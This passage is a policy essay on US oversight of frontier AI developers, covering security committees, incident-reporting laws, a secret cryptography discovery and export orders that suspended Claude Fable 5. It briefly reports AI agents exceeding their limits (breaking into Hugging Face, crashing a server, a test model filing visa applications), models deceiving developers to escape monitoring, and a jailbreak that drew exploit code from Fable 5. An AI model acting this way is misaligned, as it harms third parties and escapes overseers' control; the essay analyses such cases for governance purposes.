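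The company usually nominates and pays both the security director and the monitor. The security director sits on the board, sees information on matters covered by the company's agreement with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), such as who can access customers' data, and may have a veto over those matters. The monitor has no vote but inspects the company and reports to the government. The company and CFIUS negotiate these terms case by case and seldom publish them. Under the model contract of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), CFIUS terms do not replace DCSA's own, so a foreign-owned company with classified contracts may need both sets of terms.

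Verstein found mixed results for security at the defence contractors and concluded that such agreements were often a poor choice because of their high cost. The evidence is thin because the government won't release a list of the companies or of their failures. Verstein nevertheless suggested that the approach might suit some American-owned firms, including banks so large that their collapse would damage the whole economy. These banks are closer to the position of an AI developer, because the danger they pose comes from their own business rather than from a foreign owner.

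### Would these agreements work for AI developers?

Some AI developers may already need one of these agreements. If a developer with a powerful foreign shareholder wants classified contracts, DCSA's ordinary rules apply and suit the purpose well. They would also help prevent one form of theft, in which a foreign investor with a board seat could ask to see the company's research.

Government-approved directors are much less suited to judging whether a model is too dangerous to release than to controlling access to information. A government security committee mostly has to decide whether certain information could reach certain people, and it can settle many cases with rules about visits, email and shared offices. A committee judging a frontier model has to estimate how much harm strangers could do with it and how well its safeguards would hold up, which a security clearance doesn't qualify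 anyone to do. Verstein points out that many of the approved directors also have little business experience, and there is no reason to expect them to know more about machine learning.

The government also has less leverage over an AI developer than over a defense contractor. A contractor that refuses the terms of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) loses its classified work, which may be most of its business. Anthropic or OpenAI could give up classified contracts and still sell to the public, so the government would need a new law or a negotiated agreement to get approved directors onto their boards.

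The proxy agreement requires directors to put the US national interest first and the company's interests second. At a defence contractor, this mainly means keeping secrets from the owner. At an AI developer, it could justify either holding back a dangerous model or quickly giving it to the NSA before China builds one as good. OpenAI's committee is instructed to serve a mission of benefiting all of humanity, which is better because it at least includes the people American hackers might attack with the model. But the wording is so vague that directors could use it to defend almost any decision.

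The protections for individual directors would transfer much better. An AI developer could adopt the following terms for its own safety committee:

- The company nominates the members, and CAISI can object to a nominee for stated reasons, such as a financial interest in the launch.
- The members' pay stays fixed for their whole term, and the company can dismiss them only for misconduct.
- The committee has its own technical staff, and the company's security officer reports serious incidents to it directly.
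- The members tell CAISI if executives override the committee or hide an incident from it.

Suppose AI agents crash a server during a test, as they did at OpenAI, and the managers want to restart the test three days later. Under these terms, the security officer would send the committee the records on the day of the crash. The committee's engineers could look for signs that the agents were working together, and the committee could keep the test off until it had an explanation. If the managers restarted it anyway, the committee would tell CAISI, perhaps weeks before a victim called the police.

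The main risk of this proposal is that officials angry with a company could reject its nominees until it gave in on another issue. A company that has fought with the Pentagon over military use would have good reason to fear this, especially because CAISI reports informally to the White House. The right to object should therefore be narrow, with no power to propose alternatives, and should expire after five years, as DCSA's agreements do. If even that seems too risky, the company could instead ask CAISI for an opinion on each nominee and publish it.

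### Former officials and their old agencies

The people who know an agency best have usually worked there and may still have friends and loyalties in it. Verstein found that the programme for defence contractors encouraged a cosy relationship between the government and the companies. For example, a DCSA official who hopes to become a well-paid outside director has a reason not to annoy the people who choose those directors.

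AI testing creates the same temptation. Hruby was running NNSA when its staff began testing Claude in April 2024, and she joined Anthropic's council in August 2025, about seven months after the Biden administration ended. There is no sign that NNSA went easy on the company. But the next NNSA expert who has to write a harsh report about Claude will know that Anthropic has given places to two former heads of the agency. A waiting period of a year or two before officials can advise a company their office has tested would reduce the temptation, though it would also keep out the people with the most current knowledge.

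Other ties are commercial or political. When the council began, Shanahan was on the board of Leidos, a large defence contractor, and Blunt was on the board of Nightwing, a cyber security company. Hodges and Kuiken were members of a commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, a subject in which Anthropic has a direct financial interest. Anthropic listed these posts itself. Not For Private Gain objects that two new OpenAI directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Such directors may be reluctant to delay a product that their own staff are waiting for.

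The worry with Nakasone is that information from OpenAI might reach the NSA. OpenAI holds the private conversations of a very large number of people, many of them foreigners, and the agency's job includes collecting foreign communications. Nothing public suggests that Nakasone has helped the agency collect OpenAI users' conversations. A former director may even be the best person to recognise and refuse an improper request, because the agency can't easily bluff someone who used to run it. Still, the NSA's current director now decides which models count as covered under Executive Order 14409. Nakasone should stay out of OpenAI's dealings with the agency on that decision, and OpenAI should announce this rule.

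Christiano's case is more unusual, because the government job continues alongside the OpenAI one. The OpenAI Foundation says that Christiano, as a senior adviser at CAISI, will take no part in matters related to OpenAI or in any model evaluations. This deals with the most obvious conflict, but the public loses out, because CAISI is short of staff and can no longer use a leading expert for its main task. Leaving CAISI would have avoided the conflict more fully, and the centre would have lost little more.

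In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was not an endorsement. Christiano estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI within three years, and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. One unconvinced reader replied that AI companies had captured much of the AI safety field, and resigned from a research community in which Christiano was influential. Another reader thought it sensible for some experts to join powerful institutions and give up their public voice, as long as others stayed independent.

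A third reader asked whether Christiano had signed OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company when leaving in 2021. Christiano had signed it, but had not said so publicly before and no longer held any OpenAI shares. The question matters because outsiders learn little about a confidential committee unless a member resigns and explains why. OpenAI should release every member from such agreements in writing. It should also decide in advance who checks a resignation letter for classified information, so that management can't use secrecy as an excuse to suppress the rest of it.

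## Reporting incidents and dangerous discoveries

OpenAI's safety committee can act only on what executives tell it, and governments depend on AI companies in much the same way. A company may have three kinds of news to report:

- An incident involves the company's own model, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.
- A software flaw is a mistake that the model finds in somebody else's product, such as the 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD.
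- A dangerous discovery is knowledge that helps attackers by itself, such as a mathematical shortcut for breaking encryption.

Whom a developer should tell first depends on who can repair the damage. A developer can switch off its own model, and a program's maintainers can fix their code, but a mathematical weakness in an encryption method cannot be patched. Everyone who uses the method has to replace it, which takes years, and attackers can exploit the weakness against anyone who has not yet done so. A developer can therefore describe an incident fairly openly, but should share a dangerous discovery with very few people at first.

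One event may call for two reports. If a model breaks into a company's systems through an unknown software flaw, the developer should report the break-in to the authorities and the flaw to the software's maintainers. It should not wait for the authorities to finish investigating before telling the maintainers.

### Incident deadlines

Two states have laws on reporting AI incidents, and the federal government plans its own reporting channel. These duties are separate from the audits that some states will require and from what listed companies must disclose to investors.

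| Channel | Recipient | Is the recipient a security body? | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Mostly not; it deals with disasters, but hosts the state's cyber security centre | 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No; the department regulates banks and insurers | 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
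| Super Intelligence Force, planned | A reporting system that a Pentagon official will build | Yes | None announced | None in law |

California also requires developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident is narrow, and it matters more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The law also covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's definition is similar.

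A spy who secretly copied a model's weights would therefore probably trigger neither deadline, even though such theft is among security agencies' greatest worries. The company should still call the FBI. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it under SB 53 would have depended mainly on whether OpenAI's agents had deceived it.

The start of a reporting period can also be unclear. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious behaviour to the evaluation on June 27, 2026. A 72-hour deadline counted from that day would have ended on June 30, and a 15-day deadline on July 12. Both would have ended later if counted from the day executives understood what had happened. Waiting for certainty before starting the count gives managers a reason to investigate slowly, so a company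 should count from the first credible suspicion and correct the report later if necessary.

After a developer files a report with California's Office of Emergency Services, state officials may share it with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets and national security. The developer should therefore write the report on the assumption that the NSA may read it. Members of the public can't obtain these reports through records requests and will see only a yearly anonymised summary.

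### The Super Intelligence Force

The federal channel belongs to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026. Two of its four leaders come from security bodies. Jay Clayton, its chair, is the intelligence director, and Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The other two are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

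The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. This gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the White House's account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. The members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cyber security, biosecurity and the control of models. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord that AI chief executives signed at the White House in September, which Trump has called "morally binding".

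Michael's task is to build a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). In the week of the first meeting, the four leaders warned companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. According to Stan, the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

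That case probably fell outside the state laws, because filling in a visa form does not injure anyone. The Force evidently wants to hear about much more than California or New York does, but it has not announced a deadline or a definition, and it cannot fine anyone. Companies still have reason to take the warning seriously, because officials can make trouble for a silent developer in other ways. Until the Force publishes rules, the safest course is to send it a short factual notice within 72 hours, copy any state that requires one, and follow up with a full account within 15 days.

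A better federal system could reduce duplicate reporting. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least about as strict. Even a guidance document could qualify. If Michael's system set a firm deadline and clearly listed the incidents to report, a developer might only have to report once. As long as it remains an informal request, developers will have to report separately to California, New York and the Pentagon, in slightly different terms.

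The choice of Michael's department is a problem because a company in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic has been, has good reason to fear that its admissions about a misbehaving model will come up in the next contract negotiation. American aviation has addressed a similar fear since the 1970s by having pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which, unlike the aviation regulator, cannot punish them. CAISI could play the same role for AI companies, since it has no military contracts to award and its staff could tell a serious loss of control from an embarrassing but harmless one. However, CAISI is currently short of staff, unlike the Pentagon.

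It is also unclear who will be responsible for the reports after the 120 days end, even though they would describe how attackers got past each company's defences.

### Flaws in other people's software

Once the maintainers know about a flaw, researchers customarily wait before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, made 90 days a common limit. An AI developer that reports hundreds of flaws to a few volunteers may need to wait longer or include proposed fixes with its reports.

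The government takes part in this process through a clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. According to the text published by the Federal Register, the clearinghouse's work includes coordinating the search for flaws so that teams don't scan the same code, checking that reported flaws are real, helping decide which to fix first, and distributing patches. The order sets no deadline for companies to report flaws to the clearinghouse.

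The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026. It can coordinate repairs but can't order them. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle's partners include open-source software organisations and infrastructure providers that the administration did not name, and Anthropic was expected to take part.

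Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but saw some value in help deciding which patches to install first. That help could matter a great deal to a small organisation. For example, a water company with two technicians and 300 patches to install needs to know which ten to install this week, and no single software supplier can tell it.

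A central store of unpatched flaws would let a thief steal all of them at once, already checked and ranked by severity. Without one, a thief who wants a hundred flaws has to break into many organisations, because each maintainer normally knows about the flaws in its own product. When Gold Eagle began, the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that by December financial regulators were defending their cyber security to Congress after the breach of a Treasury system. Whether or not the breach affected Gold Eagle, it shows that attackers can reach the Treasury's networks.

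A company can reduce this risk by limiting what it sends. To rank a flaw, the clearinghouse mostly needs to know which product it affects, how serious it is and whether a fix exists. It doesn't need a working exploit, which can stay with the finder and the maintainer. Officials who want to check that the flaw is real could watch a demonstration on the company's own machines. The clearinghouse will sometimes count the same flaw twice because neither report contains enough detail, but that seems an acceptable tradeoff. It should also delete each record once most users have installed the patch.

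The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it is responsible for both defence and spying. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws that it finds. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, considers the process tilted towards secrecy. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he recalls the Heartbleed bug of 2014, which let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of servers. Bloomberg, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and exploited it. The NSA denied this. A developer can prevent officials from holding back a warning by sending it to the software's maintainers no later than to the clearinghouse.

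### The encryption case of 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in encryption are the best example so far of a dangerous discovery. VandeHei dates the companies' private talks with the administration to the summer of 2026 and reports that the secret was kept for months. In this account, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Both companies and the government have since confirmed that the warnings took place, but not the dates or the estimate of what more computing power could do.

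The next two reports rely on unnamed sources. In mid-November, according to The Information, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises both reports. It is unclear whether the NSA's request came before Chen's instruction, so Chen may have been responding to the agency or taking a precaution on OpenAI's own initiative.

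#### Two sets of findings

Anthropic then confused nearly everyone by publishing papers on a different finding on November 30. They described a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies new "post-quantum" standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to carry out the attack, and the NSA announced no plans to abandon ML-KEM, one of the affected standards. The secret findings concerned other methods, some of which people use today. Johnson (2026) reasonably called the disclosure process "messy and confusing" in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

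On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office confirmed in a joint statement that American companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, the NSA published more urgent guidance for the owners of national security systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) adds that the guidance told operators to remove several older methods, including some common on ordinary websites.

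Both messages could be true, since a system that is safe today may still take years to replace. But officials did not say which methods were weak or how weak they were, so people guessed. One cryptographer inferred from the NSA's list that there was an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very commonly used to secure websites. Another, Bruce Schneier, heard from a reliable source that one such curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use for attacks nobody could carry out in practice. The Financial Times' sources said that RSA-2048, another widespread standard, was safe, but Cloudflare's chief executive, who said the company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Meanwhile, the price of Bitcoin fell below $52,000.

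NIST, which sets the civilian standards, might have settled some of this, but the short statement it posted late on December 3 named no algorithms. Soghoian points out that the statement also did not seem to address the secret findings. He understood that the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and risked losing access if they spoke.

#### The joint statement and the NSA's denial

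In their own account on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Both intended to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

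The companies did not announce a pause or mention a request for one, but they pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", which Johnson interpreted as resistance to restrictions on their research. Clayton issued a statement the same day praising cooperation between the companies and the government. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official who was blunter: "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

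The NSA disputed the reports of a pause on December 8 and denied that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). VandeHei had also reported a request to pause, but attributed the request only to the administration.

Somebody in government probably asked for restraint. Two outlets reported it, and the companies would have had little reason to argue publicly against slowing research if nobody had suggested it. But the public evidence doesn't show who asked, in what words, or whether either company stopped. The NSA could have asked for the riskiest work to move to a small team without regarding this as slowing AI. In that case, the reports and the denial would both be roughly accurate.

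The companies appear to have reported to the right bodies, since they had a civilian recipient, CAISI, as well as the NSA. The public announcement went much worse. Before going public with a discovery like this, a company should agree with NIST on a short notice about which kinds of system to replace first and which can wait. Attackers would get a clue from the notice, but they already had one from the NSA's list of methods to remove.

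### The case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, made the best-known argument against a pause the day before the companies' statement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that companies should take care over how they disclose an attack, particularly when defenders need time, but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure of what is safe. And nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

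Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which Fortune disclosed beside the article. This interest doesn't obviously bias the argument, since a successful attack could hurt such a company more than most.

The argument is strongest if rivals are close behind. If a Chinese laboratory will find the same weakness within months, a pause in America mostly delays the warning. The argument is weaker if only two or three companies have the models and the computing power, because by pausing they might keep an attack from existing for a year or more. Once they write an attack down, a spy can steal it, which intelligence officials reportedly feared. Nobody outside the companies and the agencies can judge how large the lead is, and the companies have a commercial reason to oppose restrictions whatever its size.

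A reasonable middle course is for a company to keep looking for weaknesses with a small team on isolated computers, but stop once it knows a method is unsafe, without writing the full attack. It can use the computing power it saves to test the replacements. This is fairly close to what the NSA reportedly wanted, apart from the pause.

The problem is that only the NSA would supervise it. According to the reports that Faisal summarises, the agency had itself spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards without sharing the results. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and was exploiting them. Only people with access to classified information can answer, and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If the agency had known and kept quiet, the world would have lost years when it could have replaced the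 weak methods without rushing. NIST should therefore have at least one security-cleared cryptographer on any such team, with the right to object when the NSA wants to keep a weakness secret.

### The NSA's review of academic papers in the 1980s

The NSA has tried to restrain outside cryptographers before. In the 1970s university researchers began publishing in a field that governments had largely kept to themselves. In 1978 the government issued a secrecy order barring George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, from discussing an invention Davida had applied to patent. It withdrew the order after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked to talk with universities, and the American Council on Education, which represents them, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group.

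In 1981 the group recommended an experiment in voluntary review. A researcher would send the NSA a manuscript before publication. The agency would read it promptly and could ask the researcher to change, delay or withhold it, explaining its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. The researcher could refuse. Either side could take a disagreement to a five-member committee, which could only give advice. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would appoint three from names suggested by the National Academy of Sciences. Davida, a member of the group, dissented and saw no need for any restraint on research.

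Some researchers sent the NSA their papers for review, often while also circulating them to colleagues, and the agency objected to few of them. The review gave the NSA an early look at part of the field and helped both sides avoid a fight over the legal controls Inman had suggested, but it did little to keep knowledge from spreading. Foreign researchers had no reason to take part, and papers already shared with colleagues were hard to recall. In 1989 the NSA persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle, but a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who put it online.

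The NSA has an easier task in some ways with AI companies in 2026 than it had with professors in 1981. It has only a few companies to persuade, and Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen not to publish their methods, whereas professors' careers depended on publishing. But the earlier review began after the research was finished and covered only its publication. The reported 2026 request went further, because it would have stopped people from finding out whether the encryption they rely on is safe.

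The advisory committee is the part most worth reviving. Today, a company that disagrees with the NSA about a discovery has nobody independent to consult, and its customers cannot know about the disagreement. A new committee could consist of cryptographers with security clearances, most of them chosen by the National Academy of Sciences. It would have two weeks to give nonbinding advice on whether research should continue and what to tell the public. The committee should publish how many cases it hears each year and how often the NSA prevailed.

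## When a security body can delay or block a release

Federal law does not require a developer to show the government a model before release, and the testing programme in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. But when a company decides whether to take part, it considers that the government can also restrict its exports, end its contracts and discourage its other customers. Refusing a security agency is therefore riskier for an AI company than it was for a professor in the 1980s, who could publish even if the NSA disagreed.

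At a House committee hearing in July 2026, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau BIS, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the route in the executive order (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Department had used those tools on Anthropic a month earlier.

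### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

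Researchers at Amazon found a narrower jailbreak. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out two conflicting accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because the flaws were already known and other public models could find them too.

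On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, gave no reason and set no end date, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

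Under US export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Releasing controlled technology to such a person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to their home country. The order therefore covered a bank in Paris, an Indian student in Ohio and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

It did not forbid Americans to use either model. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours the company switched off both models for everyone. Even a passport check at login would have missed some foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many businesses build a model into their own software, and that this software may send the model requests from foreign staff who have never opened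 a Claude account.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block Fable for everyone and knew that a rule about foreigners would achieve that. One official told Axios they wanted the model "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defences, which would make little sense if foreign users were the only concern.

### Is using a model an export?

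Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company privately, without public consultation, that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. BIS has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that they did not have to approve the letter and that no interagency review took place.

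Lutnick cited two provisions. One deals with exports that could serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the first provision an odd basis for an order covering foreigners from every country.

It also questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The customer sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and said in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology does not release it. The department could reply that a foreign developer can copy much of a model through distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exempt the version of ordinary software that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer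 can reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government, because an answer that helps somebody build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking such answers, but blocking every foreigner would make sense only if Anthropic's filters did not work. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The department's power over a foreign engineer who handles the weights is therefore fairly solid, but its power over somebody in Lyon who asks Fable to correct a spreadsheet is doubtful.

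A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### How the models returned

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House then asked Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had first requested a voluntary fix, and who would decide when access could resume.

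On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that the permission also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. Listing organisations avoided having to check each person's passport, and officials could have started with such a list two weeks earlier.

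The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks, DW reported. Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

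By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The safety gain was probably small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested could also reproduce the exploit.

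Anthropic added that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Asked by House members about the analysis behind the order, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. It is hard to see how CAISI's work could have justified the order if its researchers thought well of the original safeguards. Officials may have had other evidence, but they have not published it, and Anthropic has an interest in having its account believed.

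### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science, asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the US government had never before asked an American company to limit a model before launch. An unnamed source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24 and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

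OpenAI began the limited release on June 26. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process stricter than notification, in which OpenAI sent names to officials, the officials gave feedback, and customers needed clearance. OpenAI didn't want the process to become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders. The company complied because it thought this was the best route to a wide release.

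The model was below the highest level of cyber danger under OpenAI's own standard. It had found flaws in the Firefox and Chromium browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it had not built a complete working attack on its own.

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions were entirely up to the companies, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

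Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not describe them. He also said that government testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
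| What they used | A legal order with penalties | A request |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody at first; listed organisations got Mythos 5 after two weeks | Partners whose names OpenAI had given the government |
| Wait for ordinary users | 19 days | 13 days |
| Changes to the product | A new classifier, described publicly | "Many changes", not described |

The second case was much less disruptive, but the first probably helps explain why OpenAI agreed to a limited launch. After June 12, OpenAI knew what a refusal could lead to. It might have accepted one anyway, because it had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic.

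### Models stopped in private

The public knew about both of these cases but may not know about others. VandeHei reported in December 2026 that the NSA occasionally slows the release of models, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". VandeHei does not name the models, so "several" may include Fable and Mythos. If officials have rejected a model, the White House's July statement that companies alone decide whether to release one was untrue or is out of date.

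Barrett reported that the NSA later denied it was slowing AI. The agency was responding to reports about encryption research, and its denial doesn't settle whether it has delayed releases.

Private rejections are harder to challenge than the June order because an unannounced model has no customers to complain if it is blocked. Outsiders also could not tell a private rejection from a company's own safety decision, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September. OpenAI cited its own safety tests, and there is no sign that officials were behind the decision.

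### The dispute over de facto licensing

Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that companies need approval in practice although no law requires it. Adam Conner makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the steps together do, because officials now influence the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. People from other political camps agree. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, argued that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos.

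As the White House says, no statute requires a licence to release a model inside the United States. But Lutnick wrote of approving Fable, OpenAI waited for officials before launching GPT-5.6, and Kessler told Congress what could happen to companies that stayed away. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of how the government treated the most capable models that summer. It is unclear whether the term fits every later release, because the government has not published its framework.

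The objection to secrecy is stronger than the objection to licensing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but refusing the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while a competitor with ties to the president launches its own. Nothing suggests that either has happened, but outsiders could not find out if it had. Conner adds that it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

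There is a case for some secrecy, because announcing that officials had rejected a model for its hacking ability would show spies which company to break into. But the government could publish the criteria now and the number of delays once a year without naming models. Keeping the rules secret mainly protects officials from having to apply them consistently. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy".

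### Should the government be able to stop a release?

One argument for giving a security body temporary power to stop a model is that a dangerous model can do harm faster than a court can act, and a criminal who has obtained attack code keeps it after the company fixes the model. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives the government's side of this argument, which is to stop the export first and then settle the technical merits.

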